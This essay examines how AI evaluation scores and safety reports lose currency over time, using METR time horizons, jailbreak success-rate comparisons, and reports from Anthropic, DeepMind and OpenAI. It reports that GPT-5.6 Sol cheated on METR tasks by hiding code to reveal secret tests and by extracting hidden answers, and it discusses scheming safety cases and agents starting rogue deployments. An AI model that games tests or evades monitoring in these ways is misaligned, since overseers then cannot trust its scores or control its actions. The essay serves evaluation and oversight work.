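GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating also made its time horizon almost impossible to state. METR scores most tasks automatically by checking the agent's submission. Sol sometimes included hidden code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats the attempts that involved cheating.

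| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The standard rule measures how often the model does the task as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes measures the ability to get past METR's checks. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval becomes so wide.

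The choice of scoring rule used to matter less. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news article by Smith, reports that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with exploits counted. If those figures are right, the rule changed the result by a factor of about 2 for GPT-5.4 and by more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspicious runs. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The reviewers are therefore part of the instrument, and later models will get lower scores for the same behaviour if reviewers get better at spotting cheats. Scores will rise if models get better at hiding them.

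METR fell back on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge how dangerous Sol was. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was probably the best judgement available, but it assumes that the trend continued, and the measurement is partly meant to detect a break in that trend.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents a new set of measurements from METR. The set adds tasks that take far longer than the old ones and tasks that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Tasks like this are harder to cheat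 on with a hidden exploit, but their scores depend on human opinion, which can also shift as the staff or their expectations change.

Such tasks may also be closer to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate what AI can do on real research tasks, and by a growing margin. He relies on data from inside OpenAI and Google, where tasks are messier than those in METR's suite. He mainly criticizes other people's extrapolations, and because the companies' tasks differ from METR's, a gap between the two sets of results doesn't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks. But if he is right, a given time horizon is now a weaker indicator of practical ability than it used to be.

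### Linking an old test to a new one

Evaluators eventually have to replace a worn-out test, and a change in score could then come from either the model or the test. They can separate the two by *linking*, which means running the old and new tests on the same models. If a model hasn't changed, any difference between its scores on the two tests must come from the tests or from noise.

METR changed its test in January 2026, when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). It also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 minutes on the new one. Someone who saw only those two figures might think the model had improved by 11%.

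METR also ran Opus 4.5 on the old tasks with the new software, which gave 270 minutes. This makes it possible to divide the change into two parts:

320 / 289 = (270 / 289) × (320 / 270) ≈ 0.93 × 1.19 ≈ 1.11

The new software lowered the estimate by about 7%, and the new tasks raised it by about 19%. These figures are rough because the 95% interval on the old suite ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes and some of the difference is noise between runs. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval to 170–729 minutes.

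Other models changed by very different amounts.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

No single conversion factor would turn the old figures into new ones. Opus 4.5's horizon is 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a ratio of 2.3, higher than the ratio on either suite.

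The new suite also makes progress since 2023 look faster, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the quantity it estimates has changed slightly. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts the change. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody combines the two series without adjusting for the difference.

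Linking works only while the old models are available. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on the old suite, partly because providers had withdrawn some of the others. It ran a version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before those models became unavailable, but only with the old software. Three of the four models in Facchini's start-up audit became inaccessible within a year. An evaluator who expects to change a test should therefore run the new version early.

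Some changes to a test don't require new runs. METR could apply its March correction to scores it already had, and an evaluator who replaces a grader can run the new one on stored answers from earlier models. Adding tasks does mean running earlier models on them, because those models have never attempted them. Readers can therefore compare a horizon from METR's November suite with one from Time Horizon 1.1 only by looking at models that METR measured on both.

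### Comparing attack success rates from two dates

An attack success rate can change between two dates because the system changed or because the evaluator counted differently. Chouldechova and colleagues consider two such rates comparable when both estimate the same quantity and both measure it validly.

To define an attack success rate, an evaluator has to state what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks pursue and what the attacker is allowed to do. The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. The study's method generated 392 answers to each request and selected the one that looked most harmful, while the rival generated only one. If each answer had just a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 attempts would have a 98% chance of producing at least one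 harmful answer.

They also sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with its randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, the grader judged at least one of the 50 answers harmful. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on the same model, though with a different grader.

A reported success rate can also change between dates because the evaluator changed the number of attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes one attempt per request in March and ten in June, and each attempt has a 2% chance of success on both dates. The share of requests with at least one success rises from 2% to about 18%, but the system hasn't become any less safe.

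Attack methods improve too, so evaluators have to decide whether to keep them fixed. Repeating the March attacks in June shows whether the system still resists those attacks, which the provider may have specifically blocked in the meantime. Using the best attacks available on each date shows how exposed the system is to current attackers, but a change in the results could then come from the system, the attacks, or both. If the March version is still available, an evaluator can separate the two effects by running the June attacks on both versions.

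Even with the same attacks and the same number of attempts, the grader may make different errors on the two sets of answers. If its error rates are known for each date, rearranging the earlier formula for the expected score gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The invented grader catches 90% of real compliances and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With a true compliance rate of 2%, it flags 2.8% of all answers in March. By June the chatbot has started adding long explanations to its refusals, and the grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers. It then flags 5.7% of all answers, about twice as many as in March, although the true rate is still 2%. The formula still recovers the true rate if it uses the new 4% error rate: (5.7% − 4%) / (90% − 4%) ≈ 2%.

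The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the grader's errors. If people check 200 harmless June answers and find that the grader flagged 8, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 2% to 8%. The corrected rate could then be between zero and about 4%, which is too wide to show whether the system changed. Checking 5,000 harmless answers would narrow the range for the corrected rate to roughly 1.4% to 2.6%.

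Attack success rates from two dates are comparable if the definition of success, the mix of harmful goals and the rules for attackers stayed the same, and the evaluator corrected for any change in the grader's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's accuracy separately for each system. They found that published definitions of the rate are often ambiguous, and that correcting a comparison afterwards is often infeasible unless the original evaluators kept very detailed logs.

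## How do AI safety reports state the period their findings cover?

Readers of a safety report need to know which system a finding describes and how long they can rely on it. Some reports date their findings to a period of a few weeks, others to a model's release, and at least one developer applies a test result to models it hasn't built yet.

The table compares seven documents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents inside four companies. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which describes the model and its tests, includes a rule about later models. Anthropic's periodic risk reports assess the chance that its models contribute to a catastrophe. The table covers the part of the February 2026 report on automated research and the August edition, *Risk Report* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in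 October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's work. The last two documents, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, cover models released in September 2026.

| Document | System | Dates of evidence | Period claimed | Forward-looking claim | What would end the claim | Next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report | Most capable internal models at four companies | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | February to March 2026 | Agents' rogue deployments will become harder to stop "in the coming months" | Nothing stated in the executive summary | Late 2026, tentatively |
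| DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro model card | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | Until the next regular test | Models developed by then stay below the critical level | The next test falls due | At the regular interval |
| Anthropic, February risk report (automated research) | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Staff survey, by February 2026 | "For the time being" | Less than a 50% chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months | Lower confidence in the model's inability would require a fuller report | August 2026 |
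| Anthropic, August risk report | Several models, including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Up to 15 July 2026 | As of 15 July 2026 | – | – | Three to six months later |
| METR, October assessment | Anthropic's research, including unreleased models | An 11-week investigation | October 2026 | No significant bottleneck seen for the next 12 months | – | Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks |
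| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | At release, September 2026 | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, safety overview of Astra | GPT-6 Astra | – | At release, September 2026 | – | – | – |

A dash means that the detail is unconfirmed, not that the document leaves it out.

### A four-week window

The Frontier Risk Report has the clearest dates of the seven. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents there could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded, in the past tense, that internal agents "at the time of our assessment" plausibly had what they needed to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust against security and monitoring.

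The past tense is useful because readers saw the report much later. METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its publications, gives the release date as 19 May, 64 days after the window closed, so even the first readers were learning about the models of two months earlier.

METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be independent of public releases. Its *Progress Report March* (2026) calls this a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than the current standard of assessing one model when it goes public. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and an assessment timed to the release would miss this internal use. But a company's set of models changes more often than any single model does. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) lists three unreleased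 Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. Findings about a company can therefore go out of date quickly, even if each of its models stays the same.

The two parts of METR's finding also differ in how long they are likely to hold. If agents could start a small rogue deployment in March, more capable successors probably can too, unless the companies have improved their monitoring and security. The finding that agents could not make a deployment highly robust might not hold for more capable models. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

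That forecast gives the direction of change but not its size or date. The months could be counted from the end of the window in March or from publication in May. A security officer who read the report in September would have had good reason to think the risk had risen, but no way to tell whether it had risen enough to change a decision.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and doesn't appear to have published a second edition by mid-November. It had intended from the start to repeat the exercise, and in a November 2025 progress report METR (2025) gave its goal as "regular, comprehensive assessments" of the industry. A second edition may be hard to compare with the first, because any company in the pilot could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its private information. If METR keeps that rule, a later edition could cover a different group of companies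 without readers learning why.

### A claim about models that don't exist yet

DeepMind's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which it thinks a model could pose a severe risk. It sets a lower *alert threshold* for each one, so that a test gives a warning before a model reaches the critical level. The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card relies on the gap between the two to extend its findings until the next regular test. If the tested model does not reach the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops in that period will also stay below the critical level.

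To see how the rule works, imagine a test on which the critical level is 80 points and the alert threshold is 60. The tested model scores 55. DeepMind could then develop several stronger models before the next test and assume that all of them score below 80. The assumption holds as long as no new model scores 25 or more points higher than the tested one. It also requires the 55 to be right. If better prompting would have raised the same model's score to 70, most of the apparent margin never existed. (How large the gap should be for a given interval between tests is a separate calculation.)

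*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) objects to how DeepMind handles time in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case is a structured argument that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause such harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

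The reviewers point out that situational awareness, and some of the skills behind stealth and deception, also make a product more useful. An assistant usually works better if it understands what it can access and who relies on its work. DeepMind will therefore be "actively working to introduce many of the underlying capabilities" whose absence the safety case depends on. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case should explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it, and recommend that reviewers ask developers how long a safety case is supposed to last and why.

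This is a strong objection to any safety case without an end date. It is weaker against the rule in the model card, because DeepMind sets the alert threshold low so that models can improve between tests without reaching the critical level. The objection would hold against the rule only if models improved between tests by more than the gap between those two levels. Still, if the developer is deliberately building these abilities, nobody can assume slow progress, and DeepMind needs evidence that the gap is wide enough.

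The safety case could also fail without any change in the model. DeepMind argues that an AI would need exceptional stealth to sabotage a company, because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human staff from doing so. This argument holds only if oversight of the AI stays about as good as that oversight of staff. Barrett and colleagues describe how an earlier model, or staff who rely on it too much, could weaken a company's safety systems in ways that a later model could exploit. The later model would then need less stealth than the safety case assumes.

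DeepMind's paper lacks some of the definitions a reader would need to tell when its safety case stops applying. It doesn't specify whether the "AI model" is only the language model or also includes its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. If DeepMind added memory, a reader couldn't tell whether the safety case still covered the new system. The paper doesn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

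Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind's case as unusually explicit about its structure and about some of the doubts that could defeat it. They couldn't establish whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment or published it only as research. The lack of an end date would matter less if it was only research. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them before the review began and could comment on a draft, but it doesn't seem to have answered the objection publicly.

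### Anthropic's staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so the tests could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) identifies several faults in this survey. The most important question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Employees who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 45% would have had to choose the same answer, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey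 would not have shown that the chance was very low.

METR thought the survey's wording could also have lowered answers. Anthropic told respondents at the start that it would use the survey to help rule a higher risk level in or out, and it put the main question in a table of capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 employees at first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Because it followed up only on the higher-risk answers, it could catch overstatements of the risk but not understatements. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these employees, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

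One of the five never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the miscount. It recommends the original version (METR, 2026), which lists the miscount as a significant issue.

METR also disputed whether the survey addressed the right risk. Research could speed up enough to cause the harms that Anthropic was worried about without being fully automated. For example, AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while humans still choose the overall direction.

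These are all problems of instrument validity, and they would have been just as serious on the day the survey closed. In a later survey of its own, METR (2026) still describes surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, because they are cheap and can address questions that researchers could hardly study otherwise. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include staff surveys among their proposed measures of automated AI research, but recommend combining several measures because none is sufficient alone.

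Despite its criticisms, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6. By May, METR had done its own evaluation of the model, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field of research. Support for the February conclusion grew over time because it concerned one model that people could keep studying. This evidence didn't cover stronger models, and METR noted that neither the risk report nor its review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI had already tested by then.

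Anthropic called the risk low "for the time being" but gave no end date. The three-month period in its survey question ended around the time METR's review appeared. Anthropic did say it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Outsiders can't easily check that condition because it depends on Anthropic's confidence rather than on a visible event, such as the release of a new model.

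### From under 1% to 26% in six months

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude leads under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

This rise is a separate problem from the faults in the survey, which would have been weak evidence even if the index had stayed at 1%. If Anthropic had instead asked 1,000 well-informed employees a neutral question in February, their answers could have been accurate at the time and still misleading about August.

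The index doesn't show that the employees were wrong, either. They were asked whether one model could soon replace a junior researcher, while the index covers all work that Claude models led at the company. A share below 1% in February fits well with Anthropic's view that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research.

The index also has a validity problem, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. If Claude had led none of the research in either month, every positive rating would have been a false alarm, and the raters' false-alarm rate would have risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August. A jump that large is possible, for example if staff started to record their work differently, but it would be a surprising explanation for the whole rise, so much of the rise is probably real, even if 26% isn't the exact figure.

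METR's interviews at Anthropic also suggest a real but more limited change. METR reports, in passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The same article cites a commentator who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. That projection assumes that a fast rise over a few months will continue.

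### When the evidence is older than the report

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August covering the period to 15 July. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* explains that these reports cover events until a month before publication. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within that month, so a customer who opened the report to learn about the company's latest model would have found evidence from before the model's release.

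Stating the coverage date at least lets readers notice the gap. In an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) printed an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025 and a completion date of 26 October at the top. That gap was 67 days, more than twice as long as the one in August 2026.

Readers can't tell from the coverage date whether they can compare one edition with the next. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. If it found its models below the threshold in both months, readers couldn't see whether the models had moved closer to the old threshold. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and readers need to know how much new models, new evidence and changed methods each contributed. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment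 concerns* (2026) says reports usually come three to six months apart, which is long enough for models, evidence and methods all to change.

A recent outside review may contain no recent evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They describe it as relatively lightweight and state that they relied solely on Anthropic's August report. That report covered the period to 15 July, 97 days before the review was published. The review could therefore assess whether Anthropic had reasoned well from its evidence, but not whether the conclusion still held in October.

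METR handled this better on 5 November, when it published one document about July and another about October. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold "at the time".

METR and Anthropic were assessing the same models on the same date, so elapsed time does not explain that disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered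 it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

In its second document, METR estimated that in October Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Based on benchmark scores, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

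According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 system card gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September, about six weeks before METR published its estimate of about two. These figures do not establish that the speed-up increased, because the first is a minimum and the second is a central estimate, so they could both be correct with no change in between. METR's estimate also included recent internal models. Thezvi reports that adding them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so new data can move the figure even if the pace of research stays the same.

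The October evidence again includes staff surveys, which pose a similar difficulty. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The 12-fold estimate does not measure the speed-up of Anthropic's research as a whole, which METR puts at around twofold. The doubling could be informative if employees overestimate their productivity by a similar factor each time, but the polls were informal and METR found them hard to interpret.

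METR also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in capabilities over the next 12 months. It added that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in its current view. This is more useful than a forecast that says "in the coming months", because readers know when the period ends and how little confidence METR has in the forecast.

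However, readers can't easily check whether the forecast still holds. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public doesn't know which bottlenecks to watch. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies accelerate too. He also promised an analysis by Anthropic "in the coming weeks" that would cover where the company stood against its own safety policy.

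### Findings tied to a release

The Opus 5.5 system card and OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra each assess a model around the time of its release, as is usual. Readers can therefore use the model's name as a rough date for the findings, but they can't tell from it whether the filters or tools around the model have since changed.

A single card can also contain findings that become outdated at different times. The estimate that AI had sped up research by at least 1.5 times describes Anthropic, although it appears in a document about Opus 5.5. If the company starts using a stronger internal model, that estimate can become outdated even if Opus 5.5 has not changed and the rest of the card remains accurate.

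OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and began releasing the model two days later. The "Critical" rating describes what the model can do, so it should stay true for longer than any conclusion that Astra is safe enough to release. That conclusion depends on safeguards and access rules that OpenAI can change at any time and that users may find a way around.

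## What should a report contain so that readers can tell whether it still applies?

To judge whether a finding still applies, a reader needs to know at least which system the evaluator tested and when. Published research often omits one or both. Iacono audited 40 empirical studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median age of the newest model in each study was 281 days when the study appeared. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review. The newest model in the remaining study, a laboratory report, was 49 days old.

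By the time they appeared, 35 of the 40 studies included at least one model family that already had a newer public version. Only 7 gave a precise identifier, such as a dated snapshot, and only 3 had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor model. Faster publication would not have been enough to prevent this. One article appeared three days after its journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. The newest models in three preprints posted on 15 July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

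These figures can't show how common the problem is, because Iacono chose the 40 studies to cover a wide range of tasks and publication types, not at random. An AI model suggested candidates, and he chose among them and coded the studies alone, without a fixed search string. All 40 tested an OpenAI system, which may partly reflect how he searched.

A much larger audit found similar problems. In *Frontier Lag*, a preregistered study, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full stated when the evaluation took place. About 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested.

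The missing dates also made the audit harder, because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when many of the tests were run. They measured how far each paper's models were behind the best model available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of general capability. The median gap was 10.45 points overall, but 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score. The difference may arise because researchers who report dates also test newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late, which would exaggerate the overall gap. Neither audit focused on safety reports, but readers of those reports need the same details.

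### Model age and claim currency

Iacono measures *model age*, the time from a model's release to the publication of the study that tested it. Model age differs from the age of the result. In one study of human social decisions, the newest model, GPT-4o, was about 477 days old at publication, but the researchers had run their last tests 46 days before publication.

Model age is also a poor guide to *claim currency*, Iacono's term for whether a conclusion still holds. In his audit, one programming benchmark found GPT-5.5 to be the strongest model tested, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 four days before the paper appeared. The paper was already out of date as a guide to the best available model. Another study asked students about their experience of a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which was about 758 days old. Its findings about students could stay informative for longer if they don't depend on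 GPT-4o's specific capabilities.

Iacono therefore recommends deciding whether each claim in a paper needs updating, instead of treating the whole paper as current or obsolete. His table sorts claims into four types.

| Type of claim | Examples | Sensitivity to change | Minimum reporting or update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Pass rates, "AI cannot do X" | High after a major new model or a change in the test set-up | Full model details, dated wording, a note on newer models, and a small retest if the conclusion might change |
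| Behaviour of a deployed system | Refusals, tool use, cost | High when the product, access route or policy changes | The full configuration, and a trigger for review |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Types of failure, effects of prompts | Variable, since a pattern may persist while the score changes | A retest of representative failures, and a statement of which mechanism should generalise |
| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, adoption | Often lower | Model details, and a check on whether the effect depends on the product's abilities |

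One safety test can support several of these claims. In Facchini's start-up audit, the size of the elite premium changed within a year but the pattern across models persisted, which is consistent with the third row. An evaluator who reports both should therefore state separate conditions for reviewing each result.

Iacono hasn't validated the table, and it's unclear whether two people would sort the same claims in the same way.

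### Iacono's six reporting practices

The six practices follow a study from its design to its later updates:

1. **State how current the claim has to be.** The researcher says whether it is an observation from one date, a claim about current abilities, a claim about a deployed product, or a finding about people that should outlast the model.
2. **Publish "Model Facts".** This is a record of the exact model, provider, access route, region, test dates, system prompt, sampling settings, reasoning effort, tools, retrieval, number of repetitions and any model used as a grader, with costs where relevant.
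3. **Add a "frontier note" when a journal accepts the paper.** The note lists new models and system changes since data collection ended, and says which conclusions they might affect.
4. **Plan a "sentinel bridge" for important claims that are likely to change.** The researcher chooses a small set of cases in advance, such as the most difficult or safety-critical ones, and runs them on the successor model.
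5. **Keep the original analysis and publish updates as new versions.** An update includes results that weaken or reverse the original conclusion.
6. **Set a trigger for a refresh and use "dated grammar".** Iacono's template is "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C".

The third practice relies on a journal's acceptance date. A company's safety report has no such date, so the company could write the note just before publication instead. This would help readers when a report's evidence ends a month or more before the report is published.

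Iacono applied the practices to his own paper, which he wrote with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro in two days. He ended his data collection on 17 July 2026, listed two Google releases from the following days, and explained that they didn't affect his counts. He also set 17 July 2027 as the latest date for a review. But he could not complete the paper's Model Facts. He had not recorded his session times, though he could have, and ChatGPT did not show him which exact version of the model had answered or how OpenAI had routed his requests. Only OpenAI could have supplied the version and routing details.

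### Keeping track of the test as well as the system

Iacono's practices mostly address changes in the system. The test can also change or become less useful over time, which Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) address in *EVALUATION CARDS*. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and combined the recommendations into a reporting framework. They also built a website that collects published results and flags what each one leaves out.

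One part of the framework, "Later Use & Maintenance", asks an evaluator to provide:

- a version number for the test and a log of changes, so that readers know which scores they can compare
- criteria for valid reuse on new models
- triggers for reconsidering the test, such as saturation or contamination
- a plan for updating or retiring it
- a named maintainer, and a way to report problems

For the invented test of 1,000 harmful requests, the reuse criteria might include chatbots that answer in text but exclude agents that can browse the web. The retirement plan might be to stop using the test once its requests have leaked into training data. A later reader could then see that a score was unreliable even if the chatbot had never changed.

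Very little of this information is available so far. The website covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. It has a field for whether a model or test is still maintained, deprecated or superseded, but the field is blank for every test. The field is new and voluntary, so this doesn't prove that evaluators refuse to provide the information. The evaluation date is also optional in the underlying data format.

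Even the basic settings are usually missing. On the site, 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of model and test. For these pairs, the outside parties provided an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers provided none.

### Rewriting an undated claim

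Suppose the provider of the invented chatbot had published its March result as "The chatbot is unlikely to comply with harmful requests." The table adds one detail at a time to this claim, and the middle column gives the finished version when read from top to bottom.

| Detail added | New wording | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version helper-2026-02-10 of the chatbot complied with 2.0% of harmful requests | Whether they use the same version |
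| Configuration | through the public API, with the default system prompt and safety filter and without tools or memory, | Whether their own set-up differs |
| Test date | on 1 March 2026, | Which updates and new attacks came later |
| Number of runs | when the evaluator sent 1,000 requests once each. | How precise the rate is |
| Intended period | The result is meant for purchasing decisions before 1 September 2026, | Whether they are relying on it too late |
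| Validity conditions | provided that the model, system prompt, filter and tools stay the same. | Whether a known change has ended the claim early |
| Owner | The provider's evaluation team will repeat or withdraw the result if any of them changes. | Whom to ask, and who has to act |

The first four details describe the test as it was run on 1 March 2026, so they never go out of date. But a reader in 2030 may be unable to repeat the test. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems keep certain documents for ten years, but doesn't require them to keep the exact model version running. A report can therefore precisely identify a model that stopped running years ago.

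The number of runs matters because a 2% rate could come from very different amounts of evidence. If the chatbot had complied in 1 of 50 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 10.5%, far wider than the March test's. The words "once each" matter too, because sending 100 requests ten times each would also produce 1,000 answers but would reveal less about how the chatbot handles requests outside the test.

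The last three details tell readers when to stop relying on the result. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends all three, based on a comparison with aviation. It says that documents about AI governance have "implicit permanent validity" by default, because they don't state when they expire. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, a change of a listed kind puts the burden on the applicant to show that the earlier approval still holds. The paper would have AI documents name the events that end their validity, a maximum interval between checks, and the person responsible for starting a new check. (*R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that stores similar details for each piece of evidence.)

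The provider should also explain why it chose 1 September, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends for safety cases. For example, it could say that it will run the next test in August, which readers can check. Saying only that six months is standard doesn't give readers a reason they can check, because it has nothing to do with how fast this chatbot changes.

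In the original example, the provider changed the chatbot on 1 May and a company looked up the March result in June. The company could not have detected the change from the intended period, which ran until 1 September. If the provider had released a new model under a new identifier, the company could have noticed the mismatch at once. If the provider had only loosened the filter, the identifier would still have matched, and the company would have depended on the provider to announce the change or withdraw the result. When nobody announces a change, an end date limits how long the mistake can last.

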